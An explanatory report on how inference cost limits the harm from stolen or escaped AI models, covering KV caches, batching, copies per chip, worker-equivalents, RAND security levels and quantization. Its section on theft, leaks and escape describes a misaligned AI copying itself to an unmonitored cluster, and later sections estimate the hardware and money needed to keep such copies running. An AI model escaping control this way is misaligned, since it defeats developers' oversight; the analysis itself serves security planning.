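# Inference cost in threat models of stolen or escaped AI models

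## What does a thief get with a model's weights, and what must still be paid for?

Inference cost is the chips, time, electricity and money needed to run a trained AI model on a given task or for a given period. It matters to security because a stolen model is a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable chips and pays to keep them running. A threat model, which describes who might attack a system and what would follow, therefore has to cover the use of the file as well as its theft.

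The harm a stolen or escaped model can do depends on what one running copy can do, how many copies run at once, how fast they work, and how long they work before developers, governments or the people under attack respond. Inference cost mainly limits the number of copies and their speed. It can also affect what each copy can do, because many models answer better when they write at length first, which costs more. It is unclear how tightly this cost limits the harm, and how far developers and governments should rely on it when deciding which models need stronger protection and how much.

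### What the weights are, and what a theft saves

A language model is a long calculation that contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training runs text through the calculation and adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the output becomes useful. The final numbers are the model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) treated them as an AI company's most prized assets because they embody the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the cost of the most expensive training run growing roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to mid-2026. A thief avoids both the cost of the training run and the cost of the experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models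 that take up most of developers' research computing, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

A thief must still pay for inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. The developer pays for training once, but the chips must repeat the inference calculation for every piece of text. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words; three English words make about four tokens. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could produce more than 15 trillion tokens before spending what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. But figures like this apply to hardware that serves many users at once. Someone who runs a single copy on the same chips pays far more per token because of how a model handles a request.

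### One request, step by step

Suppose a copy of the model receives 4,000 tokens of instructions and has to write a 1,000-token answer. The chips first process all 4,000 tokens together, in a phase called prefill. At each layer of the model, they compute two sets of numbers for every token, its keys and values, and store them in the KV cache for use in processing later tokens. In the next phase, decode, the chips produce the answer one token at a time, adding each token's keys and values to the cache. Without the cache, they would have to recompute the keys and values of all the earlier text at every step.

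In prefill, the chips use each weight they fetch from memory for thousands of tokens, so their speed at arithmetic limits how fast they work. In decode, they must read the weights and the whole cache to produce a single token, and they do very little arithmetic with each number they read. According to *FengHuang* (2025), chips running the model Qwen3 move about 100 times as much data per arithmetic operation in decode as in prefill.

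Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, express the limit with a standard formula:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (how many bytes it can read per second), and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte read. When I is small, as in decode, B × I is far below P and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

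Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A set of chips that can read 7 terabytes per second can go through the weights 50 times a second, so one copy can write at most 50 tokens a second, or about 37 words, even with faster arithmetic.

The KV cache adds to the load. In Patel and Singh's formula its size in bytes is

2 × L × h × d × n × 2

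where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel units that each keep their own keys and values), d the length of each head's list of numbers, and n the number of tokens so far. The first 2 counts keys and values, and the last is the two bytes that each number occupies. For Llama 3 70B this comes to about 1.3 gigabytes at 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000. With the longer text, the copy in the example slows from 50 tokens a second to about 38, because the chips now read 183 gigabytes for each one. Older designs fare much worse. *PackKV* (2025) gives the case of a 7-billion-weight coding model whose cache, at 100,000 tokens, needs 50 gigabytes against 14 for the weights.

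So a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights and the caches, enough bandwidth to read them quickly, and enough arithmetic speed. Batching is the usual way to keep the arithmetic units busy. Many copies take their next step together and share one reading of the weights. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) reports that using a chip fully takes tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests in decode, whereas one request can be enough in prefill. However, copies normally cannot share a cache unless they are working from the same text. A hundred copies of Llama 3 70B with 4,000 tokens each need nearly as much memory for their caches as for the weights, so the number of copies that a set of chips can run depends on the length of each copy's text as well as the size of the model.

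Length matters most for agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. Each step needs the whole history of the session, so operators keep the cache between steps. *DualPath* (2026) gives the example of a 30,300-token prompt, 99% of which was already cached. Tokens read from the cache are also priced lower. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists $15 per million tokens written, $3 per million read, and 30 cents per million read from the cache. A thief's costs may differ a good deal from these seller's prices, but the prices indicate which parts of the work are expensive.

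### Total and active parameters

Llama 3 70B uses every weight for every token. Many of the largest models now use a different design, called a mixture of experts. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) describes this design as replacing one large block in a layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and using a router to select a few of them for each token. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameters (all its weights) and its active parameters (those it uses for any one token).

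Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in total, of which 104 billion are active for each token, with 16 of 896 experts chosen. Kimi K3 therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as a conventional model one twenty-seventh its size.

All the experts must still stay in memory, as Patel and Singh point out, because the next token may need any of them. Moonshot AI stores most of Kimi K3's weights with only 4 bits each, and the file still takes up at least 1.4 terabytes. The bandwidth needed depends on how many copies run at once. A single copy reads only the experts it uses. If a hundred copies each wrote a token at the same moment, and the router chose at random, they would use about five in six of a layer's experts. The chips would then read most of the file, though the hundred copies would share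 that reading.

For a thief, the total parameter count largely determines how much hardware is needed to run even one copy quickly, while the active count has more to do with the cost of each further token. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3. This is advice for serving customers efficiently, not a minimum, since vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, tested the expert layers on 16 chips.

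### What else a thief may lack

RAND said that besides computing power, a thief needs the model's architecture, which is the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. RAND considered this a low barrier because an architecture is a much smaller secret than the weights, more employees have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights.

Participants in a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, considered a harder case, in which the thief has only the weights file. The file would list the blocks of numbers with their sizes, and probably with names that hint at their function. The thief could try common choices for some missing details and see which gave sensible output. One participant guessed that working out the rest would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of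 the model was new. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. The participant recalled that Google's Gemma had taken real effort to get working even with a paper and a faulty implementation available, but also thought the scenario unrealistic, since anyone who can steal the weights can probably steal some of the code too.

Kimi K3 offers firmer evidence about the code needed to run a model. Moonshot AI shared details of the architecture before the release and contributed code, and Nvidia and AMD worked on versions for their chips. Even with this help, vLLM had to change central parts of its software, mainly because Kimi K3 stores information about earlier text in an unusual way that did not suit existing methods of reusing a cache. The fast code for 4-bit experts also did not support one of the model's mathematical functions, so without new work the software would have used a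 slower method. A thief with an equally unusual model would have no help from the developer and, once the model ran, would probably get fewer tokens from the same chips.

This qualifies a claim in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), that a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" with no further investment in research. The claim seems right for a model that public software already supports, but "immediate" is too strong for a new architecture. The same report counts methods of running models cheaply among the secrets that developers may need to protect separately. Still, the delay may be short. Kimi K3's model card lists optimizing chip code among the model's uses, so a thief could use freely available models to write the missing code.

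Tools also matter, but they are easier to get. With tools such as Python, Kimi K3's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rises from 43.5 to 56.0. Agent software from the model's developer, Moonshot AI, seems to add little. On the programming test DeepSWE, the model scored 67.5 with that software and 67.3 with a generic program.

### Secret theft, public leak and escape

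A developer can use its training hardware for inference. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected such hardware to run millions of instances of a model. Someone who takes the weights gets none of those chips, and the hardware available instead depends on how the model got out.

A single actor, most plausibly a state, might steal the weights and keep them secret. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* suggests that a state might want an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research, or might strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons work. It would have reason not to publish the weights, because exposure would harm its diplomatic relations. The number of copies running would then depend on the chips that this actor could spare. The victim may not know of the theft, so the copies may run for a long time before anybody responds.

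In a public leak, anyone can download the file. RAND pointed to two irreversible leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and of one from the French company Mistral in 2024, though it treated only one as a clear case of a leading model getting out. No single budget limits the number of copies, since users supply their own hardware, though most could not run a model of Kimi K3's size. Open-source programmers can also adapt their software to a leaked model, which spares each user the work. But everyone knows about the leak, and defenders can study the model.

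An escaped model runs on hardware that its developer does not control, with no person directing it. Banerjee describes a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, copying itself to an unmonitored cluster to operate without constraints. Such a model starts with no chips and no owner to pay for them, so inference cost affects whether it can keep running.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

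RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers in the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these definitions in 2026.

| Class | Roughly equivalent effort | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
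| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders with far less money but real access | Criminal groups, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates or insiders |
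| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state support | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most of their standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on a handful of top priorities | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

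The wording is more tentative at the higher levels. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. The levels describe what a defense can withstand but don't specify which level a given model should have.

The budgets in the table cover only the theft and don't directly measure how many chips the attacker could use afterward. An attacker's theft budget and computing capacity can differ widely. For example, a disgruntled employee, who belongs to OC3, might steal a frontier model without having the means to run even one copy at useful speed.

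## How many copies can a given set of chips run?

Chips that produce tokens at a known rate can run as many copies as that rate will supply:

copies = (number of chips × tokens per second per chip) ÷ tokens per second per copy

If ten chips each produce 1,000 tokens a second and each copy writes 20 a second, the chips can run 500 copies. But a chip produces fewer tokens in total when each copy has to run faster, so the calculation needs the chip's output at the chosen speed per copy, rather than a single figure for all speeds.

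### Why faster copies mean fewer copies

In decode, each step gives every copy in the batch one token. If the fixed part of a step, mainly the shared reading of the weights, takes a seconds and each copy adds b seconds for its own cache and arithmetic, then with B copies

tokens per second per copy = 1 ÷ (a + bB)

tokens per second in total = B ÷ (a + bB)

Running more copies raises the total number of tokens generated per second but slows each copy down. If each copy must generate s tokens per second, the chips can run at most (1/s − a) ÷ b copies, where a is the fixed time per token and b is the time each copy adds. This limit reaches zero when a equals 1/s, the time available for each token.

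The research organization Epoch AI worked through a case in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). It took Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips, and supposed that each copy reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Reading the weights a thousand times takes the rack 868 milliseconds. Reading the caches adds about half a millisecond per copy, and the arithmetic for prefill and decode together takes 1.5 milliseconds per copy. The chips can do arithmetic for one batch while they move data for another, so the longer of the two totals sets the time for the whole round:

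time in milliseconds ≈ the larger of (869 + 0.5B) and 1.5B

With 100 copies, each would write about 1,090 tokens a second. With 870 copies, nearly nine times as many, each would still write about 770, or roughly 30% fewer. Beyond 870, the arithmetic takes longer than the data movement, so the rack's total output stops growing and doubling the number of copies halves the speed of each. With 25,000 tokens of text per copy instead of 8,000, this turning point comes at about 130 copies.

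Those speeds assume perfect hardware. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs of a similar model, the best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and losing 5 milliseconds per step to overheads such as communication between chips. That delay alone keeps each copy below 200 tokens a second, unless the software drafts several tokens per step. Past a certain point, adding chips therefore lets a thief run more copies without making each one faster.

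Whether a thief is better off with many slow copies or fewer fast ones depends on the work. Slow copies are good enough for a job that splits into thousands of independent pieces. But if a task needs a million tokens written in order, one copy takes more than nine hours at 30 tokens a second and less than three at 100, and adding copies doesn't shorten it. An estimate of how many copies can run should therefore include their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading company at the end of 2027 will run about a million copies at 500 words a second, or 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its computing power, mostly with specialized inference chips.

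### Why counting operations gives too many copies

A common shortcut starts from a chip's arithmetic speed. Each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires about 2 operations per active parameter.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, is a useful example because several groups have measured how it runs. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026), and about 49 billion of them are active for each token, so each token takes about 98 billion operations. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists NVIDIA's B300 chip at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second. At that speed, one chip would generate 138,000 tokens a second, enough for 4,600 copies that each write 30 tokens a second, but in tests with coding agents the actual number of copies per chip is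 around 50.

The gap of nearly a hundredfold has several causes. The shortcut counts only the arithmetic done with the weights. It leaves out attention, which compares each token with the earlier text and takes more computation as the text gets longer. It also omits the work of processing input. In the coding sessions that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses, requests average about 27,000 input tokens, while *AA-AgentPerf*, the company's results page, puts the median output at about 150. The chips can take most of that input from the cache, but they must run prefill on whatever is new.

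Memory accounts for much of the remaining shortfall. During decode, the arithmetic units wait for data, as the bandwidth formula predicts. But *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that when chips serve agents, memory capacity can be the limit, leaving both arithmetic and bandwidth largely unused. Long caches fill the memory before the batch is large enough to keep the rest of the chip busy.

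The shortcut still gives a ceiling, and it is reasonable for comparing how much arithmetic two models need. But it is a poor guide to how many agents a set of chips can run, or even to how fast that number is growing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An estimate that was correct at the start of that year and grew in line with computing power would have ended it at little more than half the right figure.

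### Loading real systems with agents

Artificial Analysis measures the number of copies more directly, by adding agents to a system until it becomes too slow. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the test as it worked at its launch in June. The company recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns, then replayed the sessions on the hardware under test. Requests ranged from about 5,000 to 131,000 input tokens. The simulated agent paused after each tool call, typically for about a second, as a real agent does while a program runs.

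For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the company set three service tiers, at 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second per agent. A system passed a tier if three quarters of requests ran at the target speed or faster and 95% started producing output within 10, 5 or 3 seconds respectively. The test doubled the number of agents until the system missed a target, then searched between the last pass and the first failure for the highest load that still passed. Operators could use the same speed-ups they use with paying customers, provided output quality held up.

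NVIDIA published figures for its own chips in the lowest tier:

| System | Agents per chip | Agents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, in a rack of 72 chips | 57.5 | 61,400 |
| H200 | 1.4 | 2,600 |

The power figures cover only the chips and their memory, not cooling, networking or CPUs, so a whole data center would support fewer agents per megawatt. The speed of the lowest tier is also somewhat uncertain, because NVIDIA's table lists it as 30 tokens a second, while Artificial Analysis and another NVIDIA post give 20. If 20 is right, the same chips would run perhaps a third fewer agents at 30 tokens a second.

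A thief would probably not match the GB300 figure. NVIDIA tuned that system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The company also saw people find better settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro almost daily after the model's release. A thief with an unreleased model would not have that help.

Artificial Analysis no longer looks for a single maximum. Under its current *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it runs each system at a fixed set of loads and plots total throughput against the speed of each request. It reports the results per chip, per megawatt and per dollar of hourly rent. This suits the thief's problem better because the thief can pick any point on the curve.

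### A thief with 64 rented chips

Suppose a thief steals a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro and rents 64 B300 chips, in eight servers of eight chips each. Each server has enough memory for the weights at 4 bits, with room left for caches.

The slow end of the range is fairly easy to estimate. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test in which eight B300s handled 384 coding sessions at once, or 48 per chip. That is a little below NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 for the GB300, a somewhat faster chip in a much larger connected system. At 48 per chip, the thief's 64 chips would run about 3,000 copies. The calculation below assumes that each copy writes about 30 tokens a second at this load, roughly the lowest tier of Artificial Analysis' test.

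For higher speeds, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives the total tokens per second that one chip handles at each speed per user. These totals include input tokens, and an agent reads far more than it writes, so they can't go straight into the formula. At 30 tokens a second the total is 87,616, which would give 2,900 copies per chip, about sixty times too many. The totals can still show how the number of copies changes with speed. If a copy that writes twice as fast also gets through its input twice as fast, the number of copies is proportional to the total divided by the speed.

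At 100 tokens a second, for instance, the total falls to 8,337, less than a tenth of its value at 30, and each copy uses tokens 3.3 times as fast. The number of copies is therefore

3,000 × (8,337 ÷ 87,616) × (30 ÷ 100) ≈ 86

The same method gives the other rows:

| Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second per chip | Copies on 64 chips | Monthly rent per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87,616 | 3,000 | $66 |
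| 50 | 71,955 | 1,500 | $130 |
| 75 | 11,247 | 150 | $1,300 |
| 100 | 8,337 | 86 | $2,300 |
| 150 | 7,588 | 52 | $3,800 |
| 200 | 4,418 | 23 | $8,600 |

The rent for all 64 chips is the same in every row. At the retail price of $4.25 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis lists, it is about $199,000 for a 730-hour month. A very large cloud company that owns its chips would pay about $106,000, at $2.26 per chip-hour.

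So tripling the speed of each copy reduces the number this thief can run by about 97%. The steepest drop comes between 50 and 75 tokens a second, where the total per chip falls more than sixfold and the number of copies about tenfold. The best-performing software also changes at that point, so some of the drop may come from the settings SemiAnalysis tested. The copy counts at the fast end may also be a little low, because a copy waiting for a tool uses no tokens and a faster chip doesn't shorten the wait. Neither correction seems likely to eliminate a thirty-five-fold difference.

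The type of chip matters about as much as the choice of speed. At 1.4 agents per chip, 64 H200s would run only about 90 copies even in the lowest tier.

### From copies to human workers

Threat models often express a population of copies as a number of human workers, which makes it easier to picture. The conversion requires assuming how many tokens, hours or operations equal a day of human work, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

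Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made the most detailed estimate, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, though for a developer rather than a thief. They first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference, which could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic rates of use. Denain and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implied an output of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and they settled on a median of 19 trillion.

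Epoch AI then estimated the number of tokens in a working day in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens over eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. But a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same job, so the second uses the number of tokens models generate on real tasks. On software tasks from the testing organization METR that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the workforce to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI published a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. These figures apply only to tasks that the model can do.

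Comparing chips with brains gives a much lower number. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips match about 100,000 brains, one seventieth of the median. The brain figure is very uncertain, and it has little to do with how a language model works, since a model may use far more or far less arithmetic than a brain on the same task.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the whole industry's capacity in hours of work instead of tokens. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once with frontier models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times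 as long as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro instead, the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

That estimate is far higher than the one for OpenAI, partly because it covers every company's chips and two more years of production. It also counts an hour of an agent's time as an hour of a person's, regardless of how much the agent gets done. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

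The forum post that quotes Amodei's forecast of millions of instances shows how much the estimate can change for the same hardware. It assumes that the chips that trained GPT-4 in 100 days then run it, using 2 operations per parameter for each token. With a reported 1.76 trillion parameters, all of them active, the chips produce about 690,000 tokens a second. Tom Davidson, a researcher who made one of the earlier estimates, allowed about 13 tokens a second for everything a person writes, says and thinks. At that rate, the chips match 52,000 people. At typing speed, 1.16 tokens a second, they match 595,000, or 5.9 million if only a tenth of GPT-4's parameters are active. The post also covers the case where the model needs more tokens than a person for the same work. If it needs a thousand times as many, the chips match a thousandth as many people.

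The thief's 64 chips give a similar spread. The token rows in this table are upper limits because they are calculated as if every copy writes without pause. Fast copies would fall further below these limits because they spend a larger share of their time waiting for tools.

| What counts as one worker | 3,000 copies at 30 tokens/s | 86 copies at 100 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens a day (human thinking speed) | 32,000 | 3,100 |
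| 800,000 tokens a day (GPT-5 on software tasks, low) | 9,700 | 930 |
| 8 million tokens a day (GPT-5 on software tasks, high) | 970 | 93 |
| 40 hours of running time a week | 12,600 | 360 |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 5–30% of the chips' peak in use | 43–260 | 43–260 |

The largest figure for the slow copies is about 750 times the smallest. The last row does not account for the thief's choice of speed, because it depends only on the chips and the fraction of their peak performance in use.

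The rows that use measured tokens per task seem the best guide for agents, which read files, try things and correct their mistakes. Companies' token use also suggests that 240,000 tokens a day is too low. Epoch AI estimated from reported totals that Meta's staff used about a million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. These people use models alongside their own work, so the figures don't show how many tokens it would take to replace them. But the figures fall within the range from METR's tasks. That range would make the thief's slow copies equivalent to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 workers, on jobs that the model can do and that divide into 3,000 parts.

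## How far can quantization cut the hardware a thief needs?

The thief with 64 rented chips had enough memory in each server for the whole model. A thief with fewer or older chips might not, and would want to make the weights smaller. Their size is

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, a common precision for training, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes (TB). Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so using 8 bits halves the file size and using 4 bits quarters it. Chips also read smaller weights faster, which speeds up decode, but the rounding makes almost every weight slightly inaccurate.

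### Rounding a block of weights

MXFP4, a widely used 4-bit format, stores weights in blocks of 32. For each block, the software chooses a power-of-two scale that brings the largest weight close to the top of the 4-bit range. It divides every weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest of 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, and stores the 4-bit codes with the scale. To use a weight, the chip multiplies the rounded number by the scale.

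Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.70. A scale of 0.125 brings it to 5.6, and four of the block's weights change as follows:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.125 | Rounded | Weight the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.6 | 6 | 0.75 |
| −0.42 | −3.36 | −3 | −0.375 |
| 0.11 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest weight is rounded to zero. A finer scale would preserve it, but then 0.70 would fall outside the range. One unusually large weight therefore makes the rounding coarser for the other 31 in its block. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format reduces this problem by using blocks of 16, but it stores twice as many scales. *QATFactory* (2026) gives the size including scales as 4.25 bits per weight for MXFP4 and 4.50 for NVFP4.

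### Why a 4-bit model leaves a thief little to gain

Anyone who has the 16-bit weights can round them after training. This takes little computing power, but the model has not been trained to handle the rounding errors. The alternative is quantization-aware training, which trains the model with rounded weights. At each training step, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits, converts them back and runs the model with the result. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the training method gets no signal about which way to adjust it. *InfiX-V1* (2026) explains that the software therefore ignores the rounding when calculating adjustments. It applies them to a precise master copy of the weights, where small changes can add up until a weight rounds differently.

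DeepSeek trained the experts of its V4 models to tolerate 4-bit weights, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and serves them at 4 bits. Moonshot AI did the same for Kimi K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, according to its model card on Hugging Face. Someone who stole such a model from the servers that run it would get 4-bit weights, so the developer would already have made the fourfold saving in memory. Reducing the weights to 3 bits would save at most another quarter of the memory, and reducing them to 2 bits at most half, but the model would not have been trained to tolerate either.

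Quantizing DeepSeek V4 Pro to 4 bits saves little space. The official file takes up about 865 gigabytes (GB). Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, lists a volunteers' 4-bit version at 828 GB, only 4% smaller, and a 2-bit version at 498 GB. The 2-bit version averages about 2.5 bits per weight, presumably because its makers kept some parts at higher precision.

A developer that serves its model at 8 or 16 bits leaves a thief more to gain.

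### Fitting the weights on a server

By the formula, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, and SemiAnalysis lists 180 GB of memory for NVIDIA's B200 chip, so a server of eight B200s has 1.44 TB. That would leave 40 GB for the KV caches of all copies combined.

In practice, Kimi K3 does not fit on one B200 server. The expert dimensions in its Hugging Face configuration file work out to about 2.72 trillion parameters. At 4.25 bits each, these take up 1.446 TB, already slightly more than the server holds, and Moonshot AI left the attention layers and several other parts unquantized. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, confirm that the model is too big for the server. They put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, and use it as a public stand-in for them. If they are right about the size,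 a thief with one of those models would face a similar problem.

The next chip up, the B300, solves this problem. NVIDIA (2026) converted Kimi K3 to NVFP4, which reduced the download to about 1.6 TB, and ran it on eight B300s. Its scores on six tests stayed within one point of the original's. NVIDIA's settings allowed 32 requests at a time, with up to 196,608 tokens each, though an operator can run more requests by lowering the token limit, or the reverse. At the rental price in the earlier example, eight B300s cost $34 an hour, or about $25,000 a month, which is roughly the least it costs to run a model of this size at a useful speed.

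The formula gives 800 GB for DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists the actual file at 865 GB, which is too big for a server with eight H100s but fits on one with eight H200s. The table shows how much memory each type of server has left for caches.

| Server of eight chips | Total memory | Left after DeepSeek V4 Pro | Left after Kimi K3 (NVIDIA's version) |
|---|---|---|---|
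| H100 | 640 GB | does not fit | does not fit |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 263 GB | does not fit |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | 575 GB | does not fit |
| B300 | 2,144 GB | 1,279 GB | about 540 GB |

The number of copies a server can run depends more on the memory left after loading the model than on total memory. A B300 server has about 50% more memory than a B200 server but more than twice as much left after loading DeepSeek V4 Pro. Quilici and colleagues found a similar ratio in tests, where the B300s held about 43 million tokens of cache and the B200s about 22 million.

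Owners of H100s would have to split the model across two servers, and Kimi K3 across three. This is possible, but the chips must then exchange data over the slower connections between servers.

The limits also depend on software. NVIDIA's instructions for the first version of DeepSeek V4 Pro capped each session on eight H200s at 86,016 tokens for lack of memory. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, which covers the August version, allows the full 1,048,576 tokens, also on eight H200s, although the model file is slightly larger. The cache in these setups also uses 8 bits per number already, so a thief would have less memory left to save by quantizing it.

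Quantizing further would help most where memory is scarce. On eight H200s, the 2-bit version of DeepSeek V4 Pro would raise the space for caches from 263 GB to 630 GB, enough for more than twice as many copies if memory were the only limit. On eight B300s, the gain would be only 29%. The 2-bit version would also fit on a single H100 server. The benefit depends on how well the model still works at 2 bits.

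### What the model loses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

A quantized model can do almost as well as the original on short tests but much worse on long tasks. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compared quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters. One 3-bit version scored 96.9% on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the 16-bit original. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each, the same version solved 63% as many tasks as the original.

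The table gives results from Kim's own tests of a new method, NariQ, and from tests by Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models. Each figure is a percentage of the 16-bit original's score in the same tests. Terminal Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Version | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| Unsloth | 3.47 | 85% | 101% |
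| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 32% | 69% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

The older methods lose about a tenth of the model's DeepSWE score at 4 bits, and the loss grows quickly below 3 bits. NariQ seems to hold off the steep decline until somewhere between 2.5 and 2 bits. It does this mainly by measuring errors on tokens the model itself writes during agent sessions, and by giving more bits to the parts of the model where errors do the most harm. The results over 100% are noise. NariQ's 3-bit version solved 47 tasks and the original solved 44, with one attempt at each.

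NariQ comes from Kim's own company, and Kim tested it on one fairly small model that was available at 16 bits. The method also needs sessions written by the original model, so a thief would have to run the full version for a while to make the small one, though renting the hardware briefly would be enough. It is an open question whether the method would work as well on a mixture-of-experts model a hundred times larger that was already trained at 4 bits.

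*RTAQ* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models quantized to 2 bits often fail on long problems because they don't stop reasoning, even though they still have the necessary knowledge. About 2% of the experts largely control when the model stops. Keeping those at higher precision, with an average of 2 bits across all experts, preserved 94% to 98% of the original performance on long reasoning tests such as AIME. But Kim's 3-bit example also looked almost undamaged on AIME, so these results are weak evidence of how well a 2-bit model would work as an agent.

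*ReQAT* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why quantization harms long tasks more than short ones. A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Quantization rarely changes which token is most likely, but it makes the others slightly more likely. This does the most harm where the model should be almost certain, as with a digit or a plus sign, because one wrong digit can spoil everything that follows. As an illustration, if quantization caused one serious error per 10,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would have about a 10% chance of containing one. In a 100,000-token session, an error would be nearly certain, and the agent would have to notice and fix it.

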